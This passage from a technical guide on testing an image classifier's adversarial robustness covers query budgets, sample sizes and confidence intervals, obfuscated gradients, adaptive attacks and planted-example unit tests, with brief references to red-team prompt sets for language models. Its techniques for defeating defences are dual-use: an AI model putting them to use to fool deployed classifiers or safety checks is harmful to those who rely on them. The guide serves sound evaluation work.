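The limit of 100 queries per image represents a seller with one account who spends a day on one photograph. A seller with 50 accounts could make 5,000 queries in the same day. The team can cover both cases by attacking a smaller sample, perhaps 100 images, with up to 5,000 queries each and recording the query at which each attack first succeeds. Plotting the attack success rate against the number of queries shows how much protection the upload limit provides. If few attacks succeed within 100 queries but most do within 1,000, the company needs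 to stop people from opening many accounts.

### When memory decides the hardware

A GPU needs enough memory to run a test, whereas a slow GPU only makes the test longer. A white-box attack has to hold in memory the model's weights and the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses to calculate the gradient. The intermediate results grow with the number of images in a batch. If memory runs out, the tester can first make the batch smaller, which usually slows the attack without weakening it. The tester needs a GPU with more memory only if the model and a single image still don't fit.

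Memory is rarely a problem for a small classifier. At four bytes per weight, a model with 25 million weights takes up 100 megabytes, but one with 13 billion takes up 52 gigabytes before it processes any input, which is more than most single GPUs can hold. Huang and colleagues used GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes. They also mention an earlier study that tested a 13-billion-weight model only on unaltered inputs because attacking it would have taken too much computing.

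Storing numbers in two bytes instead of four halves the memory, but it can make the test unreliable. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks on models that link images and text were much stronger with four-byte numbers. With two bytes, rounding can erase small differences in the gradient. A team that has to use two-byte numbers should repeat part of the test with four, on a larger rented GPU if necessary, and compare the results.

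The choice of attack also affects memory use. The untargeted version of FAB calculates a separate gradient for every class at each step. This is manageable with ten classes, but Croce and Hein found it impractical for datasets with 100 or 1,000. The targeted version considers one wrong class at a time, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of classes. This is one reason they chose the targeted version for AutoAttack.

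## How many test inputs are needed?

The number of inputs a test needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. GPU time rarely limits how many inputs a team can run on a small image classifier like the marketplace's, but teams with slower models, paid queries or few labelled examples have to choose a number. The table gives the usual minimums.

| Purpose | Target | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 50% | Within 10, 3 or 1 points | About 100, 1,000 or 10,000 |
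| Rule out a failure rate | Below 1%, with no failures seen | 299 |
| Rule out a failure rate | Below one in a million, with no failures seen | About 3 million |
| Compare two models on different inputs | Tell 50% from 45% | About 1,560 for each model |
| Compare two models on the same inputs | Tell 50% from 45%, if the models' results differ on 20% of inputs | About 630 |
| Estimate a rate for each of ten classes | Within 10 points per class | About 1,000 in total |

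The figures assume 95% confidence and, for comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They account only for sampling error, because testing more inputs cannot make up for a weak attack.

### Estimating a rate

Let n be the number of images attacked, S the number that the model still gets right, and p̂ = S/n the measured robust accuracy. If the true rate is p, then in about 95% of random samples

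|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n ), with z = 1.96

The simplest interval, known as the normal or Wald interval, puts p̂ in place of p on the right-hand side. If h is the half-width that the team wants, the number of inputs is

n = z² p(1 − p) / h²

At p = 50%, this gives 96 inputs for ±10 points, 1,067 for ±3 and 9,604 for ±1. Halving the width takes four times as many inputs.

The normal interval is unreliable in small tests and at rates close to 0% or 100%. If a model withstands an attack on all 100 test images, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 inputs, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

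The Wilson interval avoids this by leaving p unknown on both sides. Squaring the inequality gives a quadratic equation for the two limits,

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

and its solutions are

p = [ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the interval moves slightly towards 50%, as if the team had added about two successes and two failures to its results.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit L is the rate at which S or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit U is the rate at which S or fewer would:

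Σ (k = S to n) C(n, k) Lᵏ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to S) C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. If S is 0, the lower limit is 0%, and if S equals n, the upper limit is 100%. This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary.

| Images still correct | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
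| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 49.0% to 51.0% | 49.0% to 51.0% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal interval for tests of language models, but Bowyer and colleagues object to it. The table shows that the choice of interval matters only for small tests and extreme rates. The Wilson interval is a good default because it works for both and takes no extra work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for pass/fail results, after trials on synthetic and real evaluation data. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(519, 1000).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives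 48.8% to 55.0% for the marketplace's first test.

That interval includes the 50% requirement. With about 2,660 images, the half-width shrinks to 1.9 points, the distance between 51.9% and 50%. But if the true rate is exactly 51.9%, half of all samples will give a lower rate, so the model would have only an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 5,430 images, and using all 10,000 raises it to about 97%.

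Looking at the results twice also gives a bad model two chances to pass. If the true robust accuracy is exactly 50%, the model has a 2.5% chance of passing at each look, or up to 5% in all. Checking after every batch can raise this much higher. The plan should fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter interval at each one, such as 97.5% for two looks.

### Ruling out a failure rate

Some kinds of failure must be rare before a model can be released. Suppose the marketplace bans knives and requires that the model put fewer than 1% of manipulated knife photographs in a permitted category. The team attacks n photographs, and the model passes only if every attack fails.

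If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of false certification at or below φ, the team needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ φ

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(φ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and φ = 5%, ln(φ) / ln(1 − p) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 photographs. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the answer is roughly 3/p. The full formula gives 2,995 inputs for a failure rate of one in a thousand, 299,572 for one in 100,000 and about three million for one in a million, which is too many for most direct tests.

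When none of n tests fails, the same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − φ^(1/n). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to sets of harmful prompts for testing language models. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.57% if there are no failures in 520 prompts, and below 0.14% if there are none in 2,100. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520.

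The 5% is the chance that a model at the limit passes. The chance that a model that passed is bad can be higher. If 90 of 100 candidate models fail on 1% of knives and the other 10 never fail, then with 299 photographs, between four and five of the bad models pass on average, along with all ten good ones, so about 31% of the models that pass are bad.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model that fails on 0.1% of knives, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 attacks. If the plan allows one failure, the team needs 473 photographs to keep the same 5% limit on false certification, and this model's chance of rejection falls to 8%. Allowing two failures requires 628 photographs. The team must choose the number of allowed failures before the test, because excusing a failure afterwards invalidates the guarantee. It must also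 choose the accepted failure rate beforehand. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares this rate to the catastrophic failure rate in aviation, which experts set through deliberation and public commitment.

Each trial has to be a full attack on a new photograph. Testing thousands of random changes to the same photograph is much easier, but it measures how common adversarial examples are near that photograph rather than whether an attack can find one. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier both ways. They estimated by random sampling that for at least 84.2% of inputs, fewer than 1 in 10,000 nearby images were adversarial examples. PGD, which searches for such examples, failed on only 1.25% of the images.

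The formula also assumes that the team can recognise every failure. This is easy when the output is a category label, but text output needs a judge, who may be wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that allows for the judge's estimated error rates and keeps the rate of false certification at the chosen level. The team needs more inputs if the judge is less accurate.

### Comparing two models

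Now suppose the team has two candidate models and wants to know which is more robust. If it attacks each on a different random set of n images, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

The team declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 SE. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap Δ must be another 0.84 SE larger, so Δ = 2.80 SE. Solving for n gives

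n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

Distinguishing rates of 50% and 45% with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists) takes 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 images for each model.

Small tests can detect only large differences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and calculated that two success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the test to detect the difference. Differences between low failure rates are even harder to detect. Kaur found that distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model.

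Testing both models on the same images usually reduces the number, because an image that is easy or hard for both models says nothing about which is better. Only the discordant images count, meaning those that one model gets right under attack and the other gets wrong. If d is their share of all images, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest detectable difference as 2.80 √(d/n), so

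n = 7.85 × d / Δ²

| Share of discordant images | Images needed to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|
| 50% (the models' results are unrelated) | 1,570 |
| 30% | 940 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 10% | 310 |

The usual test for such data is McNemar's. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does. The test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

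and declares a difference if the result is above 3.84. Say the team retrains its classifier and robust accuracy on the same 1,000 images rises from 51.9% to 56.0%. The new model gets 120 images right that the old one got wrong, and gets 79 wrong that the old one got right. Then χ² = 41² / 199 = 8.4, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.9 points. A tester who treated the two results as coming from different images would get a gap of only 1.84 standard errors and miss it.

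The team has to attack each model separately. If it reused images altered with the old model's gradients, the new model would face a weaker attack. Even separate attacks can be unequal, because an attack's success depends partly on the model. Mu and Lim (2025) therefore warn, in *Get Global Guarantees*, that the ranking of models under an attack may differ from their true ranking.

McNemar's formula needs at least 25 discordant images, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017). With fewer, the tester should use the exact version, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as b to c. The value of d is unknown before the test, but the tester can estimate it from a first batch. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) develops a procedure for this in clinical trials, where researchers count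 the discordant pairs partway through without looking at which treatment is ahead, and then adjust the sample size.

A test with too few inputs can exaggerate the differences it finds. In a worked example with a true gap of 2 points, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that 500 inputs gave a power of only about 25%. The samples that reached significance showed an average gap of about 4 points, because only an exaggerated gap could pass the threshold. With 2,000 inputs, power was nearly 80% and the exaggeration was small.

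### When the interval is wrong

Every formula so far assumes independent inputs drawn at random from the ones the model will face. The marketplace's 10,000 images are a sample of those inputs. If the team attacks all of them, it knows the attack's exact result on those images, but next month's photographs will be different, so the margin of error of ±1 point still applies.

**Inputs that differ from real use.** Suppose robust accuracy is 30% in two categories and 57.5% in the other eight. If all ten have the same number of test images, the average is 52%. But dishonest sellers may prefer the two weaker categories because they have the lowest fees. If 80% of manipulated photographs belong to those two, robust accuracy in use is 35.5%, far below the requirement. Adding a million test images in the old proportions would still give 52%. The team can correct for this by weighting each category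 by its expected share of attacks, if it has evidence of that share.

Kaur likewise argues that finding no failures on test prompts doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links those prompts to real ones. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

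**Near-duplicates.** Five photographs of the same lamp carry less information than photographs of five different lamps. If inputs come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of inputs is

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five photographs per listing and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 images give about as much information as 3,330 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±1 to ±1.7 points. The effect can be larger when clusters are bigger. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

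Grouped inputs can greatly weaken a zero-failure test. If the 299 knife photographs show only 60 knives, and all the photographs of a knife succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run only 60 trials. A clean result then rules out only failure rates above 4.9%. The simplest remedy is to draw one photograph per listing. Several attempts on one prompt also form a group.

Test images that nearly match training images cause a different error. They can make the model look better than it will be on new listings, and no interval corrects for that, so the team should remove them.

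**Attacking only correctly classified inputs.** The interval for the first test's attack success rate is based on the 940 images the model classified correctly, not on all 1,000. To attack 1,000 such images, the team would have to draw about 1,064. Two models classify different images correctly before the attack, so comparing their attack success rates means comparing results on different sets of images. Measuring robust accuracy over all the images avoids this problem.

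**Reusing the test set.** Suppose the team tries 20 versions of its model on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. If all 20 have a true robust accuracy of 50% and their sampling errors are independent, the best will score about 53% on average, and its confidence interval won't correct for the selection. The team should tune on one set of images, perhaps 2,000, and keep the other 8,000 for a single final test. Tuning the attack on the final test images is less of a problem, because every adversarial example the attack finds is a real failure.

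### Classes and subgroups

An average can hide poor performance in one category, and the interval for a category depends only on the images in it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of which contain what a classifier is meant to detect. If it finds 88% of them, the Wilson interval, calculated from those 300 texts, is 83.8% to 91.2%. With only 30 such texts, the interval would be 71.9% to 95.5%.

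| Images per category | 95% interval near 50% | Total for ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17 points | 300 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,000 |
| 300 | ±6 points | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 10,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about ten from a category that makes up 1% of the photographs. To get usable results for every category, the team can draw the same number of images from each, then weight each category's failure rate by its real share to calculate the overall rate. The zero-failure formula also applies to each category separately, so ruling out a 1% failure rate in all ten categories takes 2,990 images, 299 from each.

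If each of ten categories has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its category's true rate is about 40%. Using 99.5% intervals lowers this to about 5%, but keeping them the same width takes about twice as many images.

The plan should also specify when a group is too small to judge. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts "insufficient sample". For groups of 30 to 40 pairs, it reports results with intervals but doesn't test for differences.

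### Where do 100, 200 and 1,000 come from?

Testers often choose a round number of inputs because earlier studies used it. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,000 ImageNet images, which they described as the common setting for black-box attacks. Using the same number makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it isn't evidence that 1,000 inputs are enough for a particular decision.

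Miller advises that new language-model tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that it takes 969 to detect a 3-point difference between two models on the same questions with 80% power. The calculation assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the difference, but the paper uses 1/9, and correcting this lowers the answer to about 730. Attack results, however, are pass or fail and vary more. If two models' results differ on 20% of images, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 images. A thousand is a sensible order of magnitude for comparisons, but not an exact threshold.

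*GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on language models, justifies its use of 200 test cases by drawing repeated samples of different sizes from its results. The intervals narrowed quickly up to about 100 cases and more slowly after that. Any interval that shrinks with the square root of n does the same, so the slowdown doesn't show how many cases are enough. At 200 cases, the average width was 6.21 points, which *GuidedBench* considers enough because the attacks it compared usually differed by more than 10. For a pass/fail rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval from 200 inputs is about 14 points wide.

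In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues measured the largest perturbation bound at which a network withstands every change within that bound on 95% of the images it classifies correctly. Reliably telling which of two networks had the higher bound took at least 200 images, or 100 if they assumed that the values followed a particular bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. These numbers apply to that measure and those networks, so a team that compares robust accuracies should use the formulas for comparing two models.

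### Selecting inputs that are likely to fail

A team looking for failures can find them faster by starting with inputs on which the model is uncertain. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test inputs on 17 models that classify program code. Choosing inputs by the model's uncertainty was effective for finding failures early, but choosing them by the model's internal representation of each input was more reliable for estimating accuracy. Results varied a lot between tasks and models, and the study covered ordinary mistakes, so its rankings may not carry over to attacks.

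Selecting images the model is unsure about makes the raw failure rate misleading. Suppose the model is unsure about 2,000 of the marketplace's 10,000 images, and attacks succeed on 90% of those and on 37.5% of the other 8,000. The overall failure rate is 48%. A team that attacks 800 of the unsure images and 200 of the others will find about 795 failures, compared with about 480 in a random sample of the same size. If the team reports 79.5% as the overall failure rate, it will overstate the rate by 31.5 percentage points.

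The correction is to weight each group by its share of all the images:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 48%

But the best sample for finding failures can give a less precise estimate of their rate. Here the interval is about ±5.4 points, compared with ±3.1 for a random sample, because most of the weight rests on only 200 images. If the team had drawn from the groups in proportion to their size, 200 and 800, the interval would have been ±2.8.

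The correction works only if every image had a known chance of selection. If the team attacks just the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence, no weighting can recover the rate for the rest. The team can still use those images to find weaknesses, and then measure the rate on a separate random sample.

### PROSAC's guarantee

PROSAC (Provably Safe Certification) uses an attack test to decide whether a model passes or fails, and it limits the probability of certifying an unsafe model. It accounts for the attacker's choice of settings, such as the step size and number of steps. Its guarantee applies to the population of inputs that the test images represent as a whole, unlike a certificate for a single image.

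The tester chooses an attack, a perturbation bound, a list of settings, a maximum risk α and a maximum chance ζ of false certification. The risk under a setting is the share of all inputs that the model gets right before the attack and wrong after it. A model counts as safe if this risk is at most α under every listed setting.

For each setting, the tester measures the risk R on n images and calculates

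p-value = min{ exp(−n·h(R, α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉) }

where h(R, α) = R ln(R/α) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − α)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n trials with a failure rate of α. Both parts limit the probability of so few failures if the true risk were above α. The tester takes the largest p-value over all the settings and passes the model only if it is at most ζ.

Feng and colleagues used α = 10% and ζ = 5% with 1,000 images. A model can then pass with up to 80 failures in its worst setting. An exact binomial test would allow 84. PROSAC's formula is stricter than necessary for pass/fail results because it also covers graded scores.

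Trying more settings doesn't weaken the guarantee. If a model is unsafe, its risk exceeds α under at least one setting, and its chance of passing that setting is at most ζ. Its chance of passing every setting, as the test requires, can't be higher. Running every setting takes a lot of computing, so PROSAC searches for the one with the largest p-value. Because the search may miss it, the formal guarantee requires a threshold stricter than ζ.

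The guarantee holds only if the test images are independent, come from the same population as the images in real use, and are not from the training data. It covers one type of attack at one perturbation bound, so a model that passes with PGD may still fail against a stronger attack. PROSAC also doesn't limit the probability of rejecting a safe model, so it may reject many safe models if the sample is small.

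PROSAC measures the risk of each attack setting separately, but an attacker can try several on the same image. If two settings each fool the model on 8% of images, with no overlap, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 16%, yet the true risk by PROSAC's measure is 8%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every setting, as in the marketplace's test, accounts for attackers who try more than one. PROSAC's measure also excludes images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so a classifier that was always wrong would have a risk of zero. A team that uses PROSAC therefore needs a separate requirement for benign accuracy.

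## How can a tester tell a robust model from a failed attack?

The marketplace's model still classified 519 of 1,000 images correctly after two attacks, but stronger attacks might have fooled it on some of those images. To find out, the tester has to examine the attacks, and can also use a certificate to get a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### What blocks an attack

A gradient attack needs a slope that leads towards higher error. Some defences remove this slope but leave the model as easy to fool as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe several ways it arises.

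**Steps without a slope.** Take a classifier with one feature and the score

s = 0.65 + 3 · r(u)

where r rounds u to the nearest 0.1 and the attacker can change u by up to 0.3. At u = −0.3 the score is −0.25 and the answer is wrong. But r is flat between its jumps, so the gradient at the starting point is zero, and PGD stays there whether it runs for 20 steps or 20,000.

A tester can fix this by keeping the rounding when computing the score but treating r(u) as u when computing the gradient. The slope is then 3, and three steps of 0.1 take the score to 0.35, 0.05 and −0.25. ART does the same by default for defences that alter the input. Athalye and colleagues found that the substitution must be used only for the gradient, because the attack became many times weaker or failed completely when they also used it to compute the score.

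If a model adds fresh noise to every input, each gradient reflects one random draw, so the attack partly follows the noise. Averaging 25 gradients at each step, each from a separate draw, cuts the random error in the gradient to a fifth.

Some defences run a network many times, feeding each output back in. The gradient is then a product of many factors and can become too small or too large for an attack to use. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the defence leaves unchanged.

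Rounding can also make gradients vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers for marks on ballot papers. Some were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero. These models looked robust until the researchers changed the measure of error that the attack tried to increase.

**Unsuitable settings.** An attack can fail even when the model's gradients are good. It may use the wrong measure of error, as in Croce and Hein's test of Auto-PGD. Its steps may also be too small. For example, 20 steps of 0.1/255 cover at most 2/255, a quarter of the marketplace's bound. Faulty library code can also make an attack fail.

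### Published defences that later fell

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the partly broken one.

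The remaining two defenses used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated as it learns. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Tramèr and colleagues then broke 13 more defences in 2020, although their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. The team chose those 13 as teaching examples, so the count is weak evidence of how often defences fail. The earlier figure of seven out of nine is better evidence, but it covers only one conference in one year.

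*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its exact gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used an approximate gradient, a sign that something was blocking the exact gradient. Another, CRDR, held up against all of these attacks. The exact gradient gave the strongest attack on CRDR or came a close second, as expected when nothing is blocking it. The approximate gradient still sometimes did better at a bound of 16/255, which is a reason to run both.

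*Auto-ART* describes blocked gradients as still an open problem in 2026 and says no single procedure covers fixed, randomised, multimodal and agent systems. Its examples include two recent kinds of defence. Diffusion-based purification cleans inputs with an image generator, and attack software has miscalculated gradients through that long process. Some settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, also block gradients and so make the model look more robust than it is.

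For text models, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that most of the non-random defences they tested had nearly 0% robustness under white-box attack.

Adversarial training has lasted better than other defenses. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on benign inputs, and its protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of input change. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

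### Checks on the attack

Suppose an engineer at the marketplace tries to improve the model by rounding every colour value to one of eight levels before classification. Benign accuracy on the 1,000 images falls from 94.0% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy under PGD rises from 51.9% to 91.5%. The engineer built the rounding into the model, so ART doesn't handle it separately and uses the exact gradient, which is zero.

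Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a blocked attack. The table restates these as checks, adds a check on attack effort, and shows invented results for the rounded model.

| Check | Reasoning | Expected result | Rounded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the bound to 1 | The attacker can replace the photograph with any other | 0% robust accuracy | 93.1%, as with no attack |
| Double the bound to 16/255 | Every change within 8/255 is also within 16/255 | A clear fall | 91.5% to 90.9% |
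| Compare PGD with random points | A directed search should beat blind guessing | PGD much lower | PGD 91.5%, random points 90.6% |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | White-box at least as low | White-box 91.5%, black-box 61.0% |
| Compare PGD with the one-step attack | PGD reads the gradient again after each step | PGD lower | PGD 91.5%, one-step 93.1% |
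| Double the number of steps | Extra steps can't make the model safer | The same or lower | 91.5%, unchanged |

The first four rows show the fault. The black-box check took only seconds because the team reused altered images saved from its test of the original model. Those images alone prove that robust accuracy on this sample is at most 61.0%.

The last two rows look normal. A blocked attack produces a perfectly flat effort curve, so this result would have met the marketplace's condition that doubling the effort must lower the score by less than one point. That condition is useful only after the other checks.

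For the check at a bound of 1, PGD should start from the original image. A random starting point that far away is mostly noise, which would fool the model even if the gradient were useless. A team that wants an intermediate check can use a bound of 128/255, which lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey square. The model then gives every image the same label, so its accuracy can be at most 10% if there are ten equally common classes.

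Some faults show up in only one check. Auto-PGD's success against one of the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* did not rise steadily as the bound increased.

A model can pass all five of the original checks and still score well only because the attack was blocked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds noise inside the network and passes all five. They trained image classifiers with and without the noise and attacked them with PGD, using 10 steps and five restarts. These are the results for one pair of classifiers at a bound of 4/255.

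| Model | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Robust accuracy, PGD with 25 gradients averaged per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 50.94% | Not needed |
| With noise | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to raise the score by almost 10 points but actually lowered it by more than 6. With an iterative attack, averaging removed the apparent gain in all 16 of the team's comparisons, but with the one-step attack a gain still appeared in 7 of them. A tester of a randomised model therefore needs both averaging and an iterative attack. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

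### Adapting the attack to the model

Once a check fails, the tester needs an adaptive attack. For the rounded model, the attack rounds as usual when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Suppose this lowers robust accuracy to 50.6%, close to the original model's.

The rounding gives so little protection because an attacker can still shift colour values by about as much on average. The eight levels are about 36/255 apart. If colour values are evenly spread, about 22% of them lie within 8/255 of a rounding threshold in the harmful direction, and the attacker can move each of those by a whole level. The average shift is then 22% of 36/255, or 8/255, the same as without rounding.

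A tester should attack the whole system, including any filter or detector, because an attack on the classifier alone may produce images that the filter rejects. The tester should also write down which parts of the system could block a gradient and how the attack handles each one. An auditor can then judge the attack without inventing a better one.

This work takes expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences without help, and it describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. A team can safely try this on its own model because a few lines of code can check any adversarial example the language model finds. If the language model finds none, that is very weak evidence that the team's model is robust.

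### Planting adversarial examples

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modify the network so that every input certainly has an adversarial example, then see whether the attack finds it. Software developers call a small test of one component a unit test, and this is a unit test for the attack. For each image, the tester takes these steps:

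1. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Anything in those layers that blocks the attack stays in place.
2. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the perturbation bound and at least one exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the inner versions in one class and the edge versions in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
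4. Scale the new layer's outputs to the same range as the old ones, because some attacks fail on very large or very small scores.
5. Run the original attack with its original settings. Every edge version is an adversarial example within the bound, so a sound attack should find one.
6. Try random points as well, about as many as the number of queries that the attack made.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The success rate of randomly chosen points measures how hard the test was. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test doesn't show that the attack is strong.

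The tester can make the test harder by using more inner versions or by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the edge versions. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and an attack that never reaches that point has failed the test.

They tried this test on one defence for which three attacks had given robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks scored lower, while the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

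The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

- One evaluation found the planted example on only 4% of images. Its code let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the unit test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
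- The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the attack in its evaluation had ignored the detector. An attack on both parts reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the planted examples escape the detector. In the other, the detector flags them, and the attack has to find a flagged example. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

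Two flawed evaluations passed the unit test. In one, the attack worked properly but pushed images away from the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, as ART's gradient attacks do if the tester leaves out the labels. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random points succeeded more than 75% of the time.

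Planted examples may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the test replaces the model's last layer, so it may miss a fault there. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement for the attack, not evidence that the model is robust. Failing doesn't prove that a defence works either, since four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken their targets.

For the marketplace, testing 100 images with 1,000 altered versions each takes 100,000 forward passes, or about a minute. Training 100 small layers and running the attack take more time, but the whole test should fit into an hour, so there is little reason to skip it.

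### Certificates

An attack can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy from above. A certificate works from the other side:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy after an attack

where certified accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right and for which the tester also has a certificate at the chosen bound.

The curved toy classifier from the beginning, s = 0.65 + 3u + 0.5v + 10uv, is simple enough to certify by hand. If neither feature can move by more than 0.1, the last three terms are at least −0.30, −0.05 and −0.10. The score therefore can't fall below 0.20, so no attack within that limit can work.

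Failing to certify an input doesn't prove that it is vulnerable. With a bound of 0.15, the same sum gives −0.10, so there is no certificate. But the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.05, so the classifier is robust there too. The sum is too low because no choice of u and v gives all three terms their worst values at once.

Methods that trace such ranges through a whole network need a lot of memory and usually special training, according to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed version g, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote:

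g(x) = the class that f(x + z) returns most often, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise on each colour value. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_A, and p_A is above 50%, then no change with a straight-line length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

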